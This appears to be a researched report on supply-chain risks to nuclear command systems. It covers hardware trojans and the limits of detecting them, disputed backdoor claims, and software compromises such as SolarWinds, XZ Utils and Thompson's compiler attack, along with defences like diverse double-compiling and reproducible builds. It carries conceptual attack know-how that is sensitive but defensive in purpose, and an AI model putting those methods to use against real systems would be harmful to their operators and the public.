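Even a dormant malicious circuit draws a little power and may slightly slow nearby circuits. Inspectors can measure these side effects, called side channels, in a suspect chip and compare them with those of a "golden chip" known to be clean.

The method works well against large additions but, according to Becker and colleagues, it typically cannot find a trojan smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip. In a chip of 10 million gates, a trojan of fewer than 1,000 to 10,000 gates would probably go undetected. A digital trigger of a few hundred gates is below that threshold, and the analogue one is far below it.

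Finding a golden chip can be as hard as making the measurement. If an attacker altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same trojan, and there is no clean chip to compare them with. Computer simulations are often too inaccurate to replace a golden chip. Inspectors can take one chip apart to establish that it is clean, but they must then assume that the others from the same batch are clean too. Side-channel comparison is therefore better suited to detecting an altered copy slipped into a delivery of genuine chips, as long as the alteration is large enough to measure.

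### Imaging the chip

A more direct check is to compare the chip with its design file. Technicians grind or etch the chip down to the layer they want, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, and use software to match the pictures to the file. This destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment and many hours. Dorschel and colleagues note that the non-destructive alternatives either need a particle accelerator as a light source or cannot show enough detail.

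Destroying the sample matters less here than it did with counterfeits, because if an attacker altered a mask, one chip from that mask is enough to reveal the change. But a small sample would still probably miss a single chip that someone had swapped into a large delivery. A government that buys ordinary commercial chips also normally has no design file to compare the inspector's pictures with, because the design company keeps it.

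Becker and colleagues set out to show that imaging could fail even with the file. They changed only the dopant, the impurity added to silicon to control how it conducts, and left every wire and visible outline as it was. They altered two designs. One was a random-number generator modelled on Intel's, of the kind computers use to create secret keys. All 128 bits of each output should have been unpredictable, but the altered version drew on as few as 32 random bits. That left an attacker about 4 billion possibilities, which a computer could search quickly. The generator still passed its own self-test and the US standards institute's test suite for random numbers. The other design was an encryption circuit that leaked its key through its power consumption while its logic worked exactly as before, so comparing inputs and outputs could not have exposed the change.

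Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon showed that such changes were not almost invisible, as had been claimed. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), they used an electron microscope to tell apart all the dopant types in a chip that legitimately uses the same principle to deter copying. They had to photograph the layer just above the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. The dispute is now mainly about cost, which remains a real obstacle. Dorschel and colleagues still describe dopant-sensitive imaging of a whole chip as expensive and hard to carry out. Yang and colleagues add that dopant changes can only rework existing circuits, so they leave little scope for an elaborate trigger. This makes them easier to catch in functional tests.

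### A trial on four generations of chip

A team in Germany led by Endres Puschner measured how well imaging works when inspectors do not know what to look for. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the trial, which the team presented in 2023. The team had the design files for four research chips and the chips themselves, whose smallest features ranged from 90 nanometres on the oldest type to 28 on the newest. Since nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, one researcher played the attacker by making 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others took several thousand images of the chips and used an algorithm to look for places where the chips differed from the files.

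The algorithm found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. The algorithm also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, or one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. A patient analyst can check 500 cells by hand, but at the same rate a chip with 100 million cells would produce more than 30,000 false alarms. The problem would be worse for AI accelerators, the very large processors that run machine-learning models, although none of these experiments tested one. Most of the false alarms in the trial came from the 28-nanometre chip, and modern accelerators have much smaller features.

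The Bochum team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would help it find the changes it had missed. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues, including three members of that team, reanalysed the images using fixed rules rather than a trained model. Their method locates the vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and checks whether a cell looks more like another type than the one the design file specifies. It found all the original changes and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips. It did worse on the 65-nanometre chip because it often mistook bright flecks in the images for vias.

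The 2023 trial used only a few changes on each chip, and its attacker had not looked for cells that resemble each other, so the perfect result on those 40 changes did not show that the method could find every change. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored their similarity from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was about 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the newest. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 40- and 90-nanometre chips. Many of the most similar pairs were a circuit and its logical opposite. If an attacker swapped two cells that scored 1, the software could do no better than chance at telling them apart. On the 65-nanometre chip, the method also missed about half of the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs, though neither pair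 was a perfect match.

This result makes better microscopes look less promising, since most of the resemblance came from the cells themselves and not from blurred images. Dorschel and colleagues limit the claim to the kind of image they had, and they did not examine whether electrical tests would catch the same exchanges. As a defence, they suggest that a designer identify the lookalike cells in advance and keep them out of a sensitive chip, which has little effect on its size or speed. A government can do this only if it commissions its own chips rather than buying them from a catalogue.

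### Checking the design itself

If the trojan was already in the design file, the chip will match the file and imaging will find nothing wrong. The Bochum trial and its sequel both rely on the file being clean. Engineers can look for trojans at the design stage with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property for every possible input. The proof covers every input, so it can in principle rule out a 64-bit trigger that random testing would almost certainly miss.

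The proof needs the design in a readable form, which the seller of a bought-in block may refuse to supply, and a complete statement of what the block must and must not do, which may also be hard to get. For example, a proof that an encryption block always produces the right output does not rule out a second circuit that leaks the key by another route. Proofs also become harder as designs grow, so engineers tend to apply them to individual blocks rather than a whole processor. Even a sound proof about a design does not show that the factory made the chip as designed. Becker and colleagues stress this limit, because their dopant changes left the design untouched.

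### Monitors that run on the chip

Some designers accept that a trojan may get through, so they add circuits that check for odd behaviour while the chip is in use. These circuits may measure how fast signals travel, or test parts of the chip each time it starts. Other designers put control circuits between blocks bought from outside suppliers so that one block cannot easily send a trigger to another.

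A monitor built into a chip comes from the same factory as the rest of the chip, so an attacker who can alter the chip can alter the monitor too. The attacker may not need to. Becker and colleagues altered a random-number generator in such a way that its self-test, which compared a checksum with a stored value, still passed. They concluded that self-tests are good at finding defects but poor at finding trojans. Yang and colleagues likewise designed their trojan to avoid disturbing the quantities that existing sensors measure. In response, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) presented a monitor for analogue trojans in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*. Even a monitor that works may detect a trojan only after the trigger has arrived, when the operators of a command system have the least time to replace anything.

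The buyer of an ordinary commercial chip has neither the design file nor the source description and cannot add a monitor inside the chip. That leaves functional tests and comparisons between chips, which are the methods that a small trojan present in every chip would most easily escape.

### The Actel dispute

In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods, two researchers in Britain, announced what they called the first documented discovery of a backdoor in a military-grade chip. The chip was the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array, which the customer configures after buying it. It was made by Actel, which had become part of Microsemi. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, they reported that they had found the backdoor among extra functions on the chip's test port, and that it was in the silicon and not in any firmware. They had also extracted the key that opened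 it, which they said would let an attacker disable the chip's security, read the customer's configuration, reprogram the chip or destroy it.

A draft became public by accident in May 2012, and many reports presented it as evidence of Chinese sabotage. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov objects that there was no accusation against China in the papers. But he had brought up China himself in an earlier letter to government bodies, which he reproduces on the same page. He introduced the finding with British officials' fears about China and mentioned that the chip was manufactured there, though he did not say that China added the backdoor.

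Microsemi replied on 31 May that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as quoted in Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company acknowledged an internal test facility. According to eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries*, it said the facility was disabled in every chip it shipped and that, once a customer had programmed a chip, nobody could enter the facility without that customer's passcode.

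Outside commentators tended to think the function had an innocent origin. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2012) thought Microsemi probably knew of it and regarded it as a debugging aid. He also suggested that it might have come with the test-port design, which Actel had bought from someone else and might not have fully understood. He thought it very unlikely that a Chinese manufacturer had added it. Scientific American's *Researchers Discover Hacker-Ready Computer Chips* cited Graham's view that it was too early to blame anyone, and treated the technical claims as not yet proven.

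Skorobogatov later wrote that he had reviewed the findings with Microsemi, which, by his account, confirmed that the function was its factory test interface. He still maintains that the interface gives an attacker full access and that only a new chip design can remove it. Both sides therefore accept that the interface exists but disagree about whether an outsider can use it without the customer's passcode. If the researchers are right, the chip has an exploitable flaw. It would be a trojan only if someone had put it there to do harm, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

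### Bloomberg's server report

The other famous dispute concerns *The Big Hack*, an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story. It reported that Chinese operatives had tiny extra chips added to server motherboards at factories working for Supermicro, an American company. The chips supposedly gave outsiders a way into the servers. The story relied on unnamed officials and company insiders, and said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

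Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report, Apple and Amazon in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which tested a sample of the company's motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer follow-up in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

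The attack Bloomberg described is technically possible and fits the taxonomy as an attack during assembly. But an extra component on a board is much easier to find and photograph than a few altered gates inside a chip. If almost 30 companies had received such boards, at least one board should have surfaced by now, but nobody has shown one in public in the eight years since the report. That is a strong reason to treat the report as unconfirmed, though it doesn't prove that every source was wrong.

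### Has anyone found one in a weapon?

No government or manufacturer has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a fielded weapon, and there is no public evidence of one in a nuclear command system. Becker and colleagues said at a 2013 conference that nobody had yet found a "real" trojan and that all known examples came from universities. Rosenfeld appears to disagree in the reference work *Trojan Taxonomy*, which says there have been reports of trojans in chips used by military equipment. The only support given is a magazine article, *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, which is too little to count as confirmation.

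The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against crude trojans than against subtle ones, because laboratory methods miss so much. Becker and colleagues thought that an attacker's main practical obstacle was understanding the target design and the tests it would face, rather than altering the silicon. A chip made only for the military may have no public specification to study. Commercial chips are easier to study, but an attacker who altered them in the factory would usually not know which ones would end up in a weapon. Altering all of them would reach the target more reliably, but would also give every other customer a chance to discover the trojan.

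## Commercial software and contractor code

An attacker who wants to alter a chip has to do so before the customer receives it. Software gives attackers more chances because the customer keeps installing new versions for as long as the machine is in service.

Bad software can reach a customer by three main routes. The product may be genuine but contain a programming mistake that an outsider can exploit. An intruder may add hidden code, called an implant, while the vendor is building the product or preparing an update. Or a contractor may give part of the work to people whom nobody has vetted. Each has happened to an organisation that works on nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines. According to the public evidence, the intruders or outside programmers reached office networks but not a command system.

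### From source code to an isolated network

Suppose a defence contractor is updating the program that turns a warning radar's detections into tracks. Its programmers write human-readable source code, and colleagues review their changes. A good reviewer catches many honest mistakes, but deliberate ones are harder to spot. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition in writing innocent-looking code that misbehaves, showed this with a problem set jointly with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Entrants wrote a short program that compared radiation readings from a warhead with a reference, and hid a way for a fake warhead to pass. In the winning entry, two files used different storage sizes for the same numbers, so the program misread its own data. A reviewer who noticed the mismatch could easily have taken it for an honest mistake.

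The program also uses other people's libraries, which use further libraries, so the contractor may ship code by authors it has never heard of. The contractor's build tools can check each library's hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. With a modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same number, so a match shows that the contractor received the file it expected. But the hash will also match if the library was already malicious when the contractor chose it.

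Next, a build server runs a compiler, which translates the source code into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Machine code is slow to examine because it lacks the names and comments that make source code readable. Reviewers who have read only the source can't vouch for the finished program unless the compiler and the server translated it faithfully.

The contractor then signs the program. A signing tool combines the program's hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the file was free of malicious code when it was signed, or that the signer was authorized to use the key.

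The radar computer is on an isolated network, so it cannot download the update. Typically, a technician downloads the file on a connected machine, checks its signature and scans it for known malicious programs. The technician then carries the file across on a disc or sends it through a device that passes data in only one direction. Checking the signature again on the isolated network shows whether the file changed on the way. But if someone steals the vendor's signing key and the vendor cancels it, the isolated machine will still accept updates signed with that key until someone brings in an updated list of cancelled keys.

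Finally, engineers test the update on a copy of the radar computer. The tests can show that the program does its job, but like functional tests of chips, they are unlikely to set off a hidden function if the attacker chose a rare trigger.

### The SharePoint flaws

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Some customers use a version that Microsoft hosts online, and others run SharePoint Server on their own computers. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint Server to get past its login checks and run their own commands. The online version did not have these flaws, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).

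Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, a day after it believes attackers first tried to use the flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) explains that the patch was only a partial fix, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency update about 12 days later. Some attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from the servers, so customers had to replace their keys as well as install the update. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third group that it believed with moderate confidence to be based in China. SharePoint Server has needed urgent repairs since then, and in August 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) warned that attackers were using two newer flaws.

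The NNSA, the Energy Department's warhead agency, was one of the victims of the 2025 SharePoint hack. The department's press secretary, quoted in Cyber Daily, said the attack began affecting the department, "including the NNSA", on 18 July. He called the department "minimally impacted" and credited its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud. He also told ProPublica that the department knew of no sensitive or classified information that had been compromised. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) had already reported much the same, citing an unnamed person. These statements date from the first few weeks, when investigators may not have known everything the intruders had done.

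The trade publication CSO later reported that foreign hackers had used the SharePoint flaws to break into the Kansas City National Security Campus, a plant that a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the NNSA. The plant makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* quotes CSO's article, in which an unnamed source says federal responders were at the plant by early August.

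ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* treats the Energy Department as having confirmed this breach and its small extent. But the phrase it quotes, "a very small number of systems", comes from a July statement about the whole department that did not mention Kansas City. ExecutiveBiz also says that the intruders did not touch the plant's production machinery, but its only support is the view of outside specialists that the plant probably keeps this machinery separate from its office network. That view is plausible but does not come from an examination of the plant. It is also uncertain who was responsible. CSO's source suspected a Russian group, while the security company Resecurity thought that Russian criminals had reused a Chinese method after it became public.

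The attackers reached office systems in the Energy Department and, reportedly, at a factory for warhead parts, neither of which is a command system. The attack was not strictly a supply-chain compromise, because the attackers exploited a mistake in Microsoft's product and did not need to tamper with the product. It is relevant to nuclear command because, if a command post ran a commercial program with a similar mistake, an attacker who could send data to the program might take control of it without the vendor's help.

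### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Intruders entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Orion was an attractive target because it was widely used in the government and had broad access to the networks it managed.

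Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the intruders put test code in an Orion update of October 2019, apparently to learn whether anyone would notice. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the companies that investigated, a malicious program on the build server checked every second whether the server had begun to compile Orion. If so, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish and restored the original. It made the swap only if the original was the expected version, because a failed build would have made SolarWinds' programmers look for the cause.

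A programmer who opened the source file before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program, which gave it a valid signature, and sent it out as usual. The security company FireEye published the first public analysis, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. It lists signed updates from March to May 2020 and describes how the backdoor disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic.

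D'Souza (2021), a GAO director, told Congress in *Cybersecurity* that nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a compromised update. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* cites SolarWinds' estimate that the intruders used the backdoor against fewer than 100 customers, and puts the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. In December 2020, about nine months after the altered updates began to go out, FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network.

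The NNSA was again among the affected customers. An Energy Department spokeswoman confirmed that the intrusion had affected the NNSA's business networks, according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*. The Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) said the department had so far found the compromise "isolated to business networks only", with no effect on essential national security functions. The department issued the statement on 18 December, within a week of the attack becoming public, while it was still investigating. More than a year later, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undetected access, SC Media reported.

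The SolarWinds breach was a true supply-chain compromise that reached a nuclear weapons agency, though not a command system. SolarWinds had advertised all five branches of the US military as customers, but no public account places Orion on a network that carries warnings or nuclear orders. In December 2020 GAO found, in a survey that left out the Pentagon, that only three of 23 civilian agencies had full procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised technology before they used it. It is unclear whether better purchasing would have helped, because a procedure that relied on checking the vendor's signature would have approved the altered update.

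### The Rolls-Royce Submarines intranet

Rolls-Royce makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, including, as Naval Technology notes, those that carry its ballistic missiles. Its submarine business hired a digital consultancy, WM Reply, to upgrade the staff intranet, and required that only security-cleared people in Britain do the work. But WM Reply used programmers based in Minsk, Belarus, one of whom was working from home in Tomsk, Siberia. The Telegraph revealed this in August 2024 in an article reproduced in full in GeoGarage's *Fears that coding work outsourced to Russia and its allies could pose national security threat* (2024).

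The Telegraph drew on the transcript of a November 2020 video call among WM Reply staff. Some of them were uneasy about the arrangement, and managers discussed how to hide it. One idea was to give the programmers the names of dead British people, and another was to have a single developer in Britain compile all the code so that it would appear to come from there. The article does not establish that the company did either. The second idea would have defeated a signature check, because a signature can identify who released a program but not who wrote it.

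Rolls-Royce learned of the arrangement in spring 2021, when someone reported concerns to it directly. The matter reached the Ministry of Defence in summer 2022, and the ministry's own investigation ended in February 2023. People who knew about the work exposed the arrangement, and no inspection of the code is known to have contributed.

Maria Eagle, the minister for defence procurement, reported the investigation's outcome in a written parliamentary answer, *Defence* (Lewis, 2024). The intranet was separate from Rolls-Royce's classified systems, and the investigation found no evidence that Belarusian nationals had access to sensitive information. The ministry also took steps to confirm that no classified information had been compromised. It imposed no formal sanctions and did not change its procurement policy.

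Eagle's answer is mainly about who could see what. There is less public evidence on whether anyone had hidden a function in the code. A ministry spokesman told The Telegraph that "at no point was the integrity of the system compromised", and Rolls-Royce said it had run full security checks on the code before using it, but neither described the checks. Accounts of what the intranet held differ. Kyiv Post, following The Telegraph, reports that it held personal details of all employees and the organisational structure of the submarine workforce. Rolls-Royce described it as a site for business updates and wellbeing support, and said that people without clearance could not use it to reach sensitive data. A staff list could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach, though it would not reveal where a submarine is.

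The outsourced code ran on an office website, although headlines such as Computing's *British submarine software outsourced to Russia, Belarus* could give the impression that it ran on submarines. Nothing published connects that website to the submarines' communications or to the system that carries British nuclear orders.

A security clearance provides evidence about a programmer, but not about the code they write. Buyers of commercial software seldom get even that evidence. ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint Server for years under a US-based supervisor. It was unclear whether any of them had a role in the 2025 attacks. Rolls-Royce could require vetting in its contract for a custom website, but customers who buy a finished product usually have no say in who works on it.

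### A volunteer's library

Much commercial software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and use. Some of the most widely used libraries depend on one or two unpaid maintainers. XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing data, depended on one. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. The maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan authority to publish new versions.

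In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a backdoor. Jia Tan hid part of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package, which Linux distributors download to build their own copies, but not in the public repository, where other programmers would look for changes. On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loaded the altered library. The login program's developers had not chosen to use XZ, but some distributors had linked the program to another library that used it.

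The backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key. Random testing had no realistic chance of triggering it, just as it would have none against a chip backdoor with a long trigger value. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than before. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that organisations use for important work. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

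There is no report that the altered library reached any military system. The case shows that a patient attacker can become a trusted supplier without breaking into anything. Jia Tan had the authority to sign the releases, so a valid signature was no defence. Because the code was open, Freund could trace a small delay in logins to its cause without asking a vendor's permission. But he was not looking for a backdoor, and a better-written one might have lasted much longer.

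### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Even a perfect review of the source code may not be enough, as Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the basic idea to an Air Force study of the security of an earlier operating system.

Thompson began with a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a backdoor while compiling it, so that one secret password always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this rule. But a compiler is also a program, and programmers normally compile each new version with an older one. Thompson therefore added a second rule, which inserts both rules into the result whenever the compiler recognises that it is compiling a compiler. An attacker has to compile this version only once and can then delete both rules from the source. From then on,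 the corrupted compiler adds both rules when it compiles the clean compiler source and adds the backdoor when it compiles the clean login source, so a reviewer would find nothing in either source file.

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this attack in 2005, and gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*. Let *C*(*s*, *X*) be the program that results from compiling *s* with compiler *X*. The tester makes two programs in turn:

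*B*₁ = *C*(*s*, *T*)

*B*₂ = *C*(*s*, *B*₁)

and then checks whether *B*₂ is identical to *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ will usually differ from *A* because different compilers produce different machine instructions from the same source. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* should reproduce *A*, which the tester can check first, so compiling *s* with *B*₁ should also give *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's rules and *T* does not, *B*₁ and *B*₂ will both be clean, and *B*₂ will not match *A*.

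*T* can have faults, as long as it has no hidden rule that would corrupt this particular compilation in the same way. An attacker would therefore have to subvert both compilers. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one known to be corrupted. The method works only if the same compiler always gives the same output from the same source, and a mismatch can have a cause other than tampering. A match proves only that *A* corresponds to *s*, so the method would not detect a backdoor written openly into *s*.

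Access may be the main obstacle for a nuclear command system, because a vendor may not release the source code of a commercial compiler, and an old military programming language may have no independent second compiler. Attackers have also found simpler ways to abuse a compiler. In 2015, Chinese app developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools from unofficial sites and unknowingly built malicious code into their apps.

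### Ingredient lists and repeatable builds

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components and versions inside a program. It is most useful when someone discloses a flaw in one of those components. After researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the Log4j library in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks searching for the library because it was embedded in other companies' products. Accurate SBOMs would have replaced much of that work with a database search. Comparing SBOMs would also show which separately bought NC3 systems share a library.

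An SBOM's completeness depends on the tool or vendor that produces it. It may miss a few hundred lines that a programmer copied from elsewhere, and it does not normally record who wrote a component or where they live. It cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has found. For a command system, the list would be sensitive, since an attacker could use it to choose which libraries to study or subvert.

Reproducible builds address a different weakness, the compromise of a build server. Programmers remove anything that varies between compilations, such as the date or folder names, so that the same source and tools always produce an identical program. Several people can then compile the source on separate machines and compare hashes of the results. An intruder who had altered one build server would have to alter all the others in the same way to avoid detection. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after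 2020, compiling its products in separate environments and comparing the results.

The table applies each check to the four cases. The entries on SBOMs and reproducible builds are hypothetical and describe what those checks could have done.

| Case | Vendor's signature | SBOM | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint | Valid | Could identify affected servers once the flaw was public | Would match, because the mistake was in the source |
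| SolarWinds | Valid | Could identify customers with the affected version after discovery | Would not match, if the second build server was clean |
| Rolls-Royce intranet | Could be valid whoever wrote the code | Would not normally show the authors' location | Would match, whoever wrote the code |
| XZ Utils | Valid | Could identify affected machines after discovery | Would match if built from the release package, but not if built from the public repository |

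Of these checks, only a reproducible build could have exposed an implant before anyone knew to look for it, and only if the finished program differed from the source that the checkers used. The checkers need that source, which the government can demand for a contractor's radar program but may have less success getting for a commercial operating system. It could still ask an independent laboratory to rebuild the product under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory could show whether the program matched its source, but people would still have to read the source to find any implant in it.

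### Updates and isolation

Isolation gives good protection against an implant like the one in Orion. That backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet to receive instructions, so it would have stayed dormant on an isolated network. Isolation gives less protection against an implant that acts on a chosen date, such as a hardware trojan with an internal clock. In a warning system, a pattern in the sensor data could also trigger an implant, because that data has to enter the network.

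Isolation also fails when people carry malicious code across the gap. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, could spread on USB drives and work without an internet connection. The plant was not part of a command system, but it was isolated from the internet and still depended on people bringing in files. American nuclear command has long depended on carried media too. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that sends nuclear orders to its forces. Few attackers would have had a suitable disk drive, which gave the network a modest protection that modern equipment does not provide.

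Operators of an isolated system must also decide how soon to install updates. If they install every update immediately, they may let in an altered one before anyone has discovered it. Waiting a year to install the Orion updates of spring 2020 would have spared a customer the backdoor, but waiting a year to install the SharePoint fixes would have left the server open to a method that criminals were already using. Fewer attackers can reach an unpatched flaw on an isolated network, so some delay for testing is reasonable there. Delay is less reasonable for equipment that accepts messages from outside, such as a radio terminal or a gateway to another network.

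When a vendor hosts and maintains software remotely, the vendor rather than the customer decides when it changes. Model files need separate checks because their weights have no source code to review.

### AI systems that search for flaws

All these judgments about delay depend on how quickly attackers can find flaws, which AI is changing. Evaluations in 2026 by AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute show that the strongest models can find and exploit software flaws with much less human help than a year earlier, and can carry out longer attacks. These results come largely from test environments, which may lack alert defenders. They apply less directly to a military program that few outsiders have seen, though anyone can study the commercial and open-source components inside it.

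Defenders can use the same systems. A vendor can search its code before release, and a maintainer with no staff can get a review they once could not have afforded. A government laboratory may also be able to examine machine code without the source code. Such a search could find deliberate weaknesses as well as accidental ones, but finding nothing does not prove that the program has none.

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, but a defender benefits from finding it only after someone has written, tested and installed a fix. A company that controls its own servers may manage this in hours. For an isolated command system, the fix must be checked, carried to the system and tested, and for some old equipment there may be nobody left who can write it. The same advance in AI could therefore make recent commercial software safer while leaving slowly updated military systems more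 exposed.

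## Cloud-derived software and AI services run by the vendor

A cloud company can fix a flaw quickly because it runs the software on its own computers and does not have to wait for customers to install the fix. Military programmes want some of that speed, and a few have adopted the methods behind it. Cloud-derived software is software built and delivered by those methods, wherever it runs. It may run in a company's data centre, in a separate one that the company operates for the government, or on government machines with no internet connection.

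Suppose the contractor updating the radar's tracking program puts it in a container, a package that also holds the libraries the program needs. The contractor's programmers start from a base image, a ready-made package that might contain a small version of Linux and some common routines, and add their own code. Many other teams may start from the same image. When a programmer submits a change, an automated pipeline compiles the program, tests it, scans it for known flaws, signs the new container and stores it. Another program then replaces the old containers with new ones. A team can do this several times a day, whereas an older military program might have one release a year.

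Engineers replace a faulty container instead of repairing it, so they can return to an earlier version within minutes. But a flaw in a base image spreads to every program built on it, and an intruder in the pipeline can insert malicious code during the build, as the SolarWinds intruders did. Daily releases also leave little time for people to review each one, so automated tests do most of the checking. Moving the containers to an isolated government network does not fix any of these problems.

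### Missile-warning software

The best official evidence of these methods in nuclear command comes from the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the Space Force's new ground system for processing data from missile-warning satellites. According to Space Systems Command, which buys it, FORGE has a shared framework that draws on commercial, government and open-source software. Raytheon helped develop the framework, and a smaller contractor, SciTec, wrote the processing applications that run on it. Space Operations Command, whose crews use the system, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the new processing software on 23 September 2025. It described the software as "containerized" and said the architecture allows continuous integration and delivery, the industry's term for an automated pipeline.

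This is direct evidence of how NC3 software is built, but not of any compromise. The squadron's parent unit provides strategic missile warning to the United States. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) lists that warning as one of three space capabilities essential to NC3.

Accounts differ on how widely the military uses FORGE. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the framework was operational at three space warning squadrons and a cyberspace squadron. Six months later, Space Operations Command called the 11th its first unit to employ FORGE. The two accounts may be compatible if the command counted only units with both the framework and the new processing software. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) reports that officials expect FORGE's command-and-control part to be fully working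 in 2028.

The list of suppliers is also growing. Taylor (2026), in *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied*, describes a $446.8 million agreement under which Kratos and four partners will link old and new ground equipment into one global network and connect it to FORGE. The rocket company Firefly Aerospace now owns SciTec (Defense Daily, *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*).

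The government owns FORGE's technical baseline, the agreed design from which engineers work, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. This ownership should make it easier to inspect the system and replace a contractor, but it does not give the government the source code of any commercial product in the system.

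The same announcement, of SciTec's $259 million contract, lists "hybrid-cloud architectures" among the next steps. A hybrid cloud usually combines an organisation's own machines with a cloud company's. The announcement does not name a cloud company or specify which work would move. The official accounts also do not identify the base images, the operating system or the people who run the pipeline, or specify whether the new software already feeds the formal assessment of a nuclear attack. They cover only warning, not the equipment that carries nuclear orders.

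### What the vendor keeps after delivery

A company that hosts a service needs administrators to repair it, and they can often read data, change programs or give other people access. Encryption protects stored data if the customer holds the keys, but most programs have to decrypt data before they can work on it. The vendor usually also receives telemetry, which consists of automatic reports on how the service is running and how people use it. An outsider who saw these reports could infer from a sudden rise in activity at a command centre that a crisis had begun, even without reading any files.

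Some vendors can also change software on machines that the customer owns. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program received the file anyway, because their setting did not cover that type of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The fault was accidental, but an attacker able to send the same kind of update could have done at least as much damage.

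Licence terms give the vendor a different kind of control. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The decision showed that a vendor can cut off a military customer over how it uses a service. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also arose from a dispute over permitted uses.

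### The digital escorts

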